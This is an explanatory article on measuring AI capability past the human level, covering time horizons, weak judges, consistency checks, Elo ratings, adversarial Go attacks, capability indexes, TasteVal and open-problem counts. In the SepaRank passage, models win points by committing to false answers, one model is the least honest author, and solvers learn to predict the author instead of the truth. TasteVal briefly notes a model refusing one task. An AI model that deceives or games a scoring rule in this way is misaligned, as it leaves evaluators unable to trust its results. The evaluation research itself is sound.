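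One explanation is that developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. This is harder when success is vague or slow to show, as with the choice of a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written critically about AI forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models fell short. But he thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

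These results make it hard to give a system a single time horizon. The length of the job doesn't explain why the models failed to design a useful evaluation, since a person might do that in a few days and models can now manage other tasks that take a person a work week.

### What is the human time of a task no person has finished?

METR's definition of human time uses only successful attempts, so at least one person must finish the task. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the 1.1 suite had no valid measured time, for example because too few people succeeded, and that METR used an expert's estimate instead.

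Even when the time is measured, ignoring failed attempts can make a task look easier than it is. Suppose ten professionals try a task, two finish in three hours, and eight give up after a full working day. METR would record three hours. This is how long the task takes people who can do it, but most professionals would need much longer or never finish.

When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, time horizons rose by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the recorded times would understate difficulty most for the longest tasks, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

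The length of a task that takes months is hard to define, because people usually divide such work among a team. METR counts something as a long task only if it can't easily be split into independent parts. By this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A large piece of software is somewhere in between, since several people can work on it at once but have to coordinate. An expert could reasonably estimate its length as the time one person would need, the time a team would need, or the team's total hours.

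A task that no person can do may have no correct human working time to estimate. Suppose mathematicians have worked on a problem for 30 years without success, and an AI system solves it. The human time for the problem could be 30 years, the combined hours of everyone who tried, or the week in which someone might eventually have had the right idea. The system has clearly done something people had not, but calling the problem a 30-year task would give a false impression of precision.

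Researchers can instead estimate a task's difficulty from which AI systems solve it, as the Rasch model does. Nguyen and Fithian calculated ability scores this way, though they also used human times to help estimate difficulty, which a plain Rasch model doesn't need. After rescaling, their scores matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly. A plain Rasch scale can include tasks that no person has finished, as long as some AI systems solve them and others fail. But it doesn't express results in hours, and the use of hours was the time horizon's main attraction for people who don't study AI.

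## How can work be graded when no judge knows the right answer?

Even when no person has finished a task, someone has to judge which systems solved it, and that judge may be much weaker than the systems. Chess researchers faced this problem twenty years ago, when they used a fairly modest engine to grade the play of world champions.

### Can a weaker judge rank stronger players?

In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) compared fourteen world chess champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, many of whom never played each other. For more than 37,000 positions from championship matches, they used the engine Crafty to evaluate both the move the champion played and the move Crafty rated best. A champion's score was the average difference between the two evaluations, so lower was better, and José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest score.

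Many readers objected that Crafty, with a rating of about 2620, was weaker than the players it was grading. The method would also give Crafty's own moves a perfect score of zero and mark down a champion who found a better move than Crafty's. Guid and Bratko argued that small errors would cancel out over so many positions.

In 2008, Guid, Perez and Bratko tested this by making the judge even weaker. An engine plays worse when it looks fewer moves ahead, so they repeated the analysis with Crafty searching from 2 to 12 half-moves deep. Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports that Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz kept the same rank at every depth. When the researchers drew 100 random samples of 500 positions, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

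Later they used three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. All three ranked Capablanca first, followed by the other champions as a group, then Euwe, then Steinitz. A full repeat with Rybka 3 gave a similar ranking of the fourteen, although Garry Kasparov moved ahead of Anatoly Karpov and Bobby Fischer did much better than he had with Crafty. The scores varied considerably between engines, so the weak judge was more reliable for the order of the players than for the distances between them.

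A weak judge can rank players correctly if its errors add about the same amount to each player's score, or if the true gaps between players are larger than the differences in those errors. Suppose player A truly loses 0.05 pawns per move and player B loses 0.10. If Crafty's misjudgements add 0.04 to both, the scores are 0.09 and 0.14, and A still ranks first. But if A often sees things that Crafty misses, the misjudgements might add 0.12 to A's score and still only 0.04 to B's. A would then score 0.17 and rank below B. The champions seem to have been close enough to Crafty in strength for one of these conditions to hold. A modern engine, which is much stronger than Crafty, might well score worse than some of them.

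Rerunning a judge at several strengths is a useful check because it doesn't require a stronger judge, but it can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. For example, Capablanca preferred simple positions, where players make fewer mistakes, and this raised his score with every engine. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would do in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

### Why correcting a weak judge saves so little

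Many AI tests use a language model as the judge because it costs much less than an expert. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that such a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and every system under test is right wherever the judge is right. A system that gets 85 questions right disagrees with the judge on 5 and scores 95, while one that gets 95 right disagrees on 15 and scores 85.

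Testers can correct for this by having experts grade a random sample of the same answers. They compare the two sets of grades to estimate the judge's average error, then adjust its overall score by that amount. This removes the bias but requires correct grades from experts, and Dorner and colleagues ask how much using the judge can reduce the number needed.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and the judge grades 90% of its answers correctly. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and the judge misgrades 100. At best, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers, along with 100 right ones. The testers can easily see that the judge flags 20% of answers, but they still need experts to find out that only half of the flagged answers are wrong.

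With expert labels alone, the variance of the estimated error rate from *n* labels is

0.1 × 0.9 / *n* = 0.09 / *n*

With the judge's help, the only remaining uncertainty is about the flagged fifth of the answers, where each flag is as likely to be false as real. The variance falls to

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *n* = 0.05 / *n*

The testers therefore learn as much from 500 labels with the judge as from 900 without it. If the judge instead missed half of the wrong answers and marked 50 correct answers as wrong, they would need about 720 labels with the judge to match the 900 without it.

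The general result depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's grades and the true ones. Even with unlimited free grades, a judge can stretch the expert labels by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that *ρ*² can't exceed one half when the judge's grades are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers. The factor is then at most two, so the judge saves at most half of the labels. This is because, as in the example, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system, and the judge's mistakes obscure what the testers want to count.

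In their experiments, the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, yes-or-no grades from a judge more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, using GPT-4 as a judge never doubled the labels' value.

The limit assumes that grading an answer is about as hard as producing it. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum factor rises to four, and it keeps rising as grading gets easier. The theorem also assumes that experts can supply some true labels. When nobody can, the testers cannot correct the judge's mistakes, so they need a way to check answers that is much easier than producing them.

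### Looking for contradictions

A judge who doesn't know the right answers may still know that two answers can't both be right. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds tests from consistency rules like this one.

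They first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any person. Leela evaluates a position on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Some changes to a position shouldn't affect its value. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it. The table shows how often Leela's two evaluations differed by more than a given amount:

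| Change to the position | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. An amateur who can't evaluate the position can still notice that these evaluations conflict.

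Searching eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling, so the rates in the table depend on how thoroughly the testers search.

For forecasting, the researchers collected 380 questions, mostly about events whose outcomes nobody could yet know, and measured violations on a scale from 0 to 1. They took most of the questions from the Autocast dataset and created about 100 new ones, partly with GPT-4's help. In 10.9% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Rewording a question changed GPT-4's answer by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. On questions about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as world records, 16% of its forecasts strongly violated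 that rule.

GPT-4 did worst on Bayes' rule, which requires that

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A)

GPT-4 had strong violations in 58.8% of these cases. This figure looks worse than it is, because the measure takes the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 already counts as strong. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 on all four checks.

A failed check proves an error, and sometimes gives its minimum size. If Leela assigns two equivalent positions values 0.8 apart, at least one of the values is wrong by 0.4 or more, though the check doesn't show which one.

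Passing consistency checks proves very little, because a forecaster that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question passes the checks for opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule without knowing anything about the world. A model can also learn to pass one particular check. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on rewording.

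The rate of contradictions is also a poor measure of capability. Leela's evaluations sometimes contradict one another, yet it beats every human player, and the researchers found that among engines of different designs, the stronger ones weren't always more consistent. Consistency checks are better for finding faults in a strong system than for ranking it against another.

### Letting rivals find the mistake

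Another way to make judging easier is to have someone else find the mistake first. An expert may need weeks to check a 50-page proof, but once someone points out that the third step divides by zero, confirming it can be easy. Marro and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle, in which an answer counts as correct until a challenger shows a specific error in it.

One model writes a question and its own answer, and a second model may challenge either. If the question stands, the second model answers it. The first model then accepts that answer or names a specific error, and the two may debate the claim for up to five turns each. A panel of other models votes on whether the claim is true. People decide only when the panel isn't unanimous, and they judge the claimed error rather than the whole answer.

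In a test of this approach, eight models wrote 352 questions across 44 areas of mathematics. After faulty questions were removed, 1,897 results counted towards the ranking. A statistical model like the Rasch formula then estimated how good each model was at answering and how difficult each question was. The resulting ranking of the models agreed fairly well with their scores on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85.

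Marro and colleagues also report that the rankings barely changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the human judges, and they take this as a sign that the method can work with judges weaker than the systems. This is weak evidence, because only 44 disputes about answers reached a person, and even poor decisions on these could hardly have changed a ranking based on 1,897 results. Authors accepted 1,201 answers without a challenge, and panels of models unanimously upheld another 566 challenges. If a wrong answer fooled the author, or a panel shared a mistaken belief, no person would have noticed.

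The questions also did little to separate the best models. The top four successfully answered between 84% and 100% of one another's questions. A model has to be able to answer the questions it writes, so models of similar strength can usually answer them too. A model far ahead of the rest could write harder questions, but the other models might be unable to find the mistakes in its answers.

### Can models test one another without a judge?

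*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes SepaRank, a method that uses no judge. A model writes a question with two possible answers and commits to one. Other models, the solvers, then assign a probability to each answer. The model that wrote the question earns points if the solvers' probabilities are widely spread, and each solver loses points according to how far its probabilities were from the committed answer.

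Rewarding the author for spread in the solvers' answers discourages questions that depend on a secret. If the author asks whether it is thinking of an odd or an even number, sensible solvers all say 50%, so the variance is zero and the author earns nothing. If three solvers say 90% and two say 10% on another question, the variance is about 0.15, out of a possible 0.25.

*how to measure intelligence beyond human scale* describes a first experiment. Eleven models played ten games of 20 rounds for each of two kinds of question, one in plain language and the other about the output of a short computer program. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places for both kinds, and GPT-4o mini came last. The models' SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with their averages on established benchmarks, although the uncertainty was large.

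The committed answer doesn't have to be true. In the program games, 87% of authors' commitments matched what the program returned, but the false ones earned 2.4 times as many points on average. GPT-5.5 won and was also the least honest author. Claude Opus 4.8 lost points partly because it was too helpful, adding comments to 92% of its programs and often explaining what they did.

Solvers learned to predict the author's answer instead of the correct one. This takes some skill, but a different one from answering correctly. One author repeatedly wrote questions about whether the current year was 2025 and committed to "yes" as the answer. It also committed to "yes" for 2026. Kimi K2.7 detected that the author did this regardless of the truth, and answered "yes" with complete confidence.

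SepaRank also can't measure how far ahead a model is when it is far above all others. If that model writes a question that only it can solve, and the rest sensibly answer 50%, it earns nothing as an author. To earn anything, it has to write questions that separate the weaker models from one another.

### An exam that people cannot pass

The blog post *Measuring ASI* proposes that an AI could prove it is superintelligent by writing questions that human experts can't answer, even with all their tools, but whose answers they can easily check.

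Secrets are a problem here too, because a question that relies on one can be very hard to answer without taking much intelligence to write. A computer can instantly multiply two large prime numbers and ask people to find them from the product. The answer is easy to check but practically impossible to find. Readers of Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, which restates the proposal, raised the same kind of objection. By then, *Measuring ASI* had added a condition that the AI must be able to solve its own exam without the answer key, which rules out the primes question unless the AI can factor the product.

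In the blog's test of the original version, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both relied on hidden information. Opus 4.6 listed ten words and asked for the rule behind them, but its first example broke the rule it then tried to state.

Canary Institute suggests that newer mathematical results meet the standard, such as the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial functions. Such a result shows that a system has done something people had not managed, but not how far beyond people the system is.

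Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to add a scale. A small language model produces a list from a rule, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The system under test sees the beginning of the list and has to continue it. The small model already has the answer because it started from the rule, so it can set questions that it couldn't solve itself.

The difficulty of a question, in bits, is

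difficulty = −log₂(probability of the rule, given the visible items) + log₂(steps needed to apply it)

The small model supplies the probability, and the rule is the easiest to search for that the examiner has found. Each extra bit doubles the estimated search effort. Across twelve models, success fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79), and none solved the hardest questions.

A list must also have only one reasonable continuation. After "a, b, b, c, c", the next letter could be *c*, if each letter appears once more than the one before it, or *d*, if every letter after *a* appears twice. The examiner therefore rejects a list when it finds a rival rule that is almost as simple. But it can't search every rule, and a much stronger system might find a simpler one that the examiner missed. The question would then be easier than its rating, or the examiner might even mark the system's reasonable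 answer wrong.

### What does a proof checker prove?

In mathematics and some parts of programming, a computer can check work without having the skill needed to produce it. The author writes the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A proof-checking program then accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The check works the same way whether a student or a superhuman system wrote the proof, even if no one understands the idea behind it.

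Marro and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. They argue that if an AI's formal proof is too long for people to read, people have to trust the AI they wanted to evaluate. This seems mistaken, because people have to trust the checker, not the AI. The checker applies the same rules to every proof, and people can run a second, independent checker if they suspect a fault in the first.

Their other objection is much stronger: the formal statement itself may be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

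*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

when *n* is greater than 2. If someone writes the formal version and forgets the word "positive", an AI can disprove it with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The checker will rightly accept this, although Fermat's theorem is true.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of names, together with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company also needed to require the output to contain the same names as the input.

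Someone therefore has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. This is usually much easier than checking the proof, because a statement of a few lines may have a proof of thousands. It can still be hard if the statement relies on many new definitions, since an error in any of them can change its meaning. Testing the definitions on simple cases helps. For example, trying zero would have exposed the mistake in the version of Fermat's theorem above.

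Proof checkers also cover only a small part of the work people want to evaluate. Translating an ordinary mathematical argument into a formal one can take more effort than finding the argument, though AI systems are getting better at this translation. Nobody knows how to state formally what makes a legal brief or research plan good.

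## Which capability measures have no fixed top?

The rules of a game decide who won, so nobody has to understand the winning moves. Games between chess programs can therefore show progress far above the human level, as Manheim noted. Ratings from such games have no highest value. Scales that link many benchmarks, some results measured in the world, and counts of solved research problems also have no fixed top, but each of these measures loses sensitivity in some range.

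### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess players, gives each player a rating. With a draw worth half a point, player A's expected score per game against player B is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, and only the gap between the two ratings matters:

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
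|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

Rearranged, the formula gives the gap for a score *s* as 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)). A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 and a gap of about 798 points. A player who wins every game has infinite odds, so the games set only a lower limit on the gap. After 100 straight wins, testers can be 95% confident that the gap is more than about 600 points, and after 1,000 wins, more than about 1,000.

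Opponents of intermediate strength make it possible to measure large gaps in skill. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., Google DeepMind, 2017) reports that an early version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Games among a series of programs gave AlphaGo Lee a rating of 3,739 and the final AlphaGo Zero 5,185. At that gap, the weaker program would win about one game in 4,000, so measuring it by direct play alone would have taken many thousands of games.

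Adding 1,000 points to every rating changes none of the predictions, so a rating is meaningful only within its pool of opponents. A chess engine rated 3,600 on a computer list and a grandmaster rated 2,800 are not necessarily 800 points apart, because engines and grandmasters rarely play rated games against each other.

Elo also assumes that strength is a single quantity. Suppose that in a ten-player rock-paper-scissors tournament, eight players always play scissors, one always plays rock and one always plays paper. The rock player wins 8 of 9 games and comes top, while the paper player wins 1 of 9. If the eight scissors players switched to rock, the paper player would win every game without having improved.

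### Draws and handicaps

In top-level engine chess, most games end in draws. AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew 839, which gave it a score of 57% and a lead of only 52 Elo points. If an engine makes a losing mistake in 10% of its games and draws the rest, its opponent scores 55%, a lead of 35 points. An even stronger opponent can't increase that lead unless it provokes more mistakes.

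The Top Chess Engine Championship therefore starts games from openings that favour one side. Two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. With a well-chosen opening, the stronger engine wins from the favoured side and draws from the other, so it takes 1.5 of the 2 points. If the opening is too lopsided, the favoured side wins both games and the engines tie 1–1. The organisers have to keep choosing positions near the boundary between a draw and a win, and the results describe play from those positions rather than from the normal start.

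Handicaps can bring the scores of two very unequal players close to 50%, where each game is most informative. In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even contest measures the difference in strength. In chess, the stronger player can start without a knight. The grandmaster David Smerdon won a match on these terms against the engine Komodo by 5 to 1 in 2020, although he would have had almost no chance in normal games.

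Handicap games measure something slightly different from ordinary strength. An engine that starts without a knight would lose to perfect play, so to win it has to set problems that a person will get wrong. Komodo was not designed for that, and the developers of Leela Chess Zero have since trained special versions for odds games. The handicap a program can give also depends on the opponent. DeepMind estimated that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, but warned that this estimate came from games between the two programs and didn't mean Master could give a top human three stones.

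### How KataGo's rating hid a weakness

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacking program beats KataGo without playing Go well. It lets KataGo surround a small group of stones with a large ring, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it's too late to save it. People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to beat programs that professionals can't beat.

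The adversary's 97% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 600 Elo points, but the adversary is not 600 points better at Go. KataGo's high rating correctly summarized its games against ordinary opponents, none of which had looked for this weakness. A rating is an average over the opponents a system has played, so even a very high one doesn't guarantee good results against a new opponent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined a KataGo version trained on hand-made examples of the attack, trained another through repeated rounds against new adversaries, and built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Testers who want to know a system's worst-case strength therefore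 have to keep developing new attacks, because one attack's failure doesn't rule out another's success.

### Linking benchmarks into one scale

Researchers can link ordinary tests much as Elo links players. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test. A newer one scores 90% on the easy test and 50% on a hard test, and the newest scores 90% on the hard test. The oldest and newest models share no test, but the middle model connects them because it took both.

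The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies this idea to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the Rasch formula with an added slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope *α* is how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the published scores. The units are arbitrary, so it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

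If the slope is 0.2, each step in the three-model example equals 11 ECI points, so the newest model is 22 points above the oldest. Real slopes vary. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on the first ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

The index has continued to measure progress as several generations of tests have saturated. Epoch AI reports that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. An index of this kind doesn't need data on human performance, so parity with humans is not a special point on its scale.

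### What happens when a model passes the hardest linked test?

Even after linking, each test is less precise near its top. With a slope of 0.21, going from 50% to 51% adds about 0.2 ECI points, while going from 98% to 99% adds 3.3. Using a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gives an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176, plus or minus 4.

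A new, harder benchmark would help, but its difficulty is uncertain at first. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores are close to zero and give little information about how much capability a good score would take. The strongest models can therefore be left with old tests on which they score near the maximum and new ones whose difficulty is poorly known. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's internal version of the index were already below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which made the estimate of that model's capability less certain.

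A model that passes everything would get no ECI, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This rule is sensible, since any number for such a model would come mostly from the method's assumptions. To avoid infinite values, the method treats a perfect score on a single benchmark as 99.9%. With a slope of 0.21, that puts the model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however far above it the model really is.

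Errors in the answer key also matter more near the top. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index rescales scores when a benchmark has a known error rate. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so a raw score of 55%, out of a possible 57%, becomes 96%. If the error rate were 40%, the same raw score would become 92%. With a slope of 0.21, that difference is more than 4 points on the index, or almost four months of progress at the recent rate.

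A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on programming and worse on tasks with images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. People fit a single scale even less well than models do. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results and finds that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. Because no single order of difficulty works for both, it tries four separate scales.

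### Rating what a task demands

Difficulty can be rated from the questions themselves, without test results. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had a language model rate each question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. The levels run from 0 to "5 and above". A model's ability on a scale is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

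They applied the method to 15 language models and 63 kinds of task, and the ratings helped predict success on new questions, including ones unlike those used to build the predictions. A rated demand doesn't change when models improve, so level 4 means the same thing even if every model can handle it. Researchers can also rate a harder task before any system has tried it.

However, testers still need tasks at about level 7 to measure an ability of 7, along with a rater that can tell them from level 6 tasks and a way to mark the answers. A rater that misses an easy way to solve a task will rate its difficulty too high, as in Hernández-Orallo's exam.

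### Forecasts, records and accidents

Forecasters can outperform every human expert and still get a fair mark, because events supply the answer key. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance given everything anyone could know. A forecaster who says 70% gets an average score of

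0.7 × (0.3)² + 0.3 × (0.7)² = 0.21

No honest method could do better on that question, but the limit is hard to find in practice because a system with better information might correctly estimate the chance at 95%, which would make a much lower average possible.

Small improvements near the limit are very hard to detect. A forecaster who says 75% when the true chance is 70% scores only 0.0025 worse on average than one who says 70%, and chance moves the difference between their scores on each question by far more. Showing the difference at the usual level of statistical significance would take about 1,300 independent questions, compared with about 80 if the error were 20 percentage points. The forecasts also can't be scored until the events are decided, and by then the developer may have replaced the system.

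Optimisation problems give results sooner. Epoch AI's Burnham recommends tests such as PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI systems can improve other models that have finished their initial training. When he wrote in May 2026, the best result was 51.1%, and he saw no reason why scores would stop rising there.

Speed records have less obvious limits. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds, including one second to read its data from disk. If a system makes the other nine seconds of work ten times faster, the total falls to 1.9 seconds, a speed-up of 5.3. If another system makes that work ten times faster again, the total falls only to 1.09 seconds. The second improvement may have been much harder to find, but it makes the program less than twice as fast as the first improvement left it.

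In mathematics too, the size of an improvement is a poor guide to how hard it is to achieve. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies two 4-by-4 grids of numbers with 49 multiplications. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48 for complex numbers in 2025, a 2% improvement that nobody had managed in 56 years.

Measures of harm, such as the number of accidents, can't go below zero. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars, which have fewer accidents than human drivers but keep to the speed limit, so nobody learns whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds. A slightly safer car and a vastly safer one could have similar records because driving at legal speeds doesn't reveal the difference.

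### How TasteVal measures research efficiency

An efficiency ratio compares how much of some resource two workers need to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, use one to measure how well models design experiments in AI research. The model under test chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100, a chip for training AI models. At least two of 24 recruited experts tried each of the eight tasks with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

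compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours, at the same score

If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because a model's multiplier often differs enormously between tasks, and there are only eight of them. (Opus 5.5 refused one.)

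Comparing a model directly with the expert creates a hidden cap. Suppose two models both reach the expert's best score after 10 hours, then one stops improving while the other doubles the score. Both get a multiplier of 4. If a model beat the expert with its first experiment, its multiplier would depend mainly on how long one experiment takes.

Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem with three reference points: GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 and the experts. They compare each model with the reference point closest to it in release date and then multiply the ratios. If a new model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, the new model scores 2.4. This works like comparing Elo ratings through a chain of opponents, and it needs a new reference point whenever models far surpass the last one.

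They also report final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

Both trends can be right, because experiments usually bring smaller gains over time. If the expert's last 20 hours raised the score by only 5%, a model whose scores are about 5% higher throughout will match the expert's final result in half the time. Its multiplier is 2, even though its final result is only slightly better. The multiplier is the right measure of how much computing a model saves, but a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean the model is 2.3 times better at research.

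The human baseline is the best of a few attempts per task, so testing more experts would probably raise it and lower every model's multiplier. Comparing models and experts at equal cost instead of equal computing hours would favour the models, since an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282 and an expert's cost $9,123. The tasks also come with a clear measure of success, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. However, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had never worked under that condition.

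TasteVal provides little evidence about whether models can invent new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' solutions contained none either, so these tasks may not require one.

### Unsolved problems as a test

A problem that experts have tried and failed to solve is above the level humans have reached. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of such problems, called Open Problems, whose proposed solutions can be checked by a computer program. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Nobody had found one when Epoch AI set the problem, but a computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. According to an August 2026 comment on Understanding AI, AI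 had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

Unlike many announcements of individual successes, the collection has a clear denominator, the number of problems a system could have solved. When OpenAI published ten mathematical advances in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success, so readers couldn't tell whether it had solved ten problems out of 12 or ten out of 1,000.

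In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. The success rate is therefore 9.3% if any progress counts and about 5.9% if only full solutions do. The model used an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result. It would presumably have solved more with more time or repeated attempts, so a success rate should be reported with the computing time and number of attempts allowed.

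OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. A rate depends as much on the list of problems as on the system, so the earlier figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse.

### Which problems belong on the list?

Anyone can make a success rate as high or low as they like by choosing easier or harder problems. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes that people can easily generate endless open problems, such as working out a very distant digit of pi, but that very few would teach anyone anything. He worries that AI is using up the good ones. Publishing a solution also makes a problem unsuitable for testing later models.

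A problem may be listed as unsolved only because nobody has found the old paper that solves it. Thomas Bloom's website collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it takes a different skill from finding a new one.

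Problems also overlap, so one proof can count as two successes if a list includes both problems it solves. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The same proof settled a separate, long-standing question by ruling out Siegel zeros.

### How hard was the problem?

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoids some of these choices by ranking problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Because the ranking comes from the literature, an AI company can't improve its result by choosing easier problems. The historical rate also supplies a human reference point, at least for mathematics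 as a whole.

However, mentions of a problem measure the attention it has received, which is only a rough guide to its difficulty. A famous problem that thousands of people have failed to solve is probably hard, but an obscure one that has been open for 50 years may be easy if only three people ever tried it.

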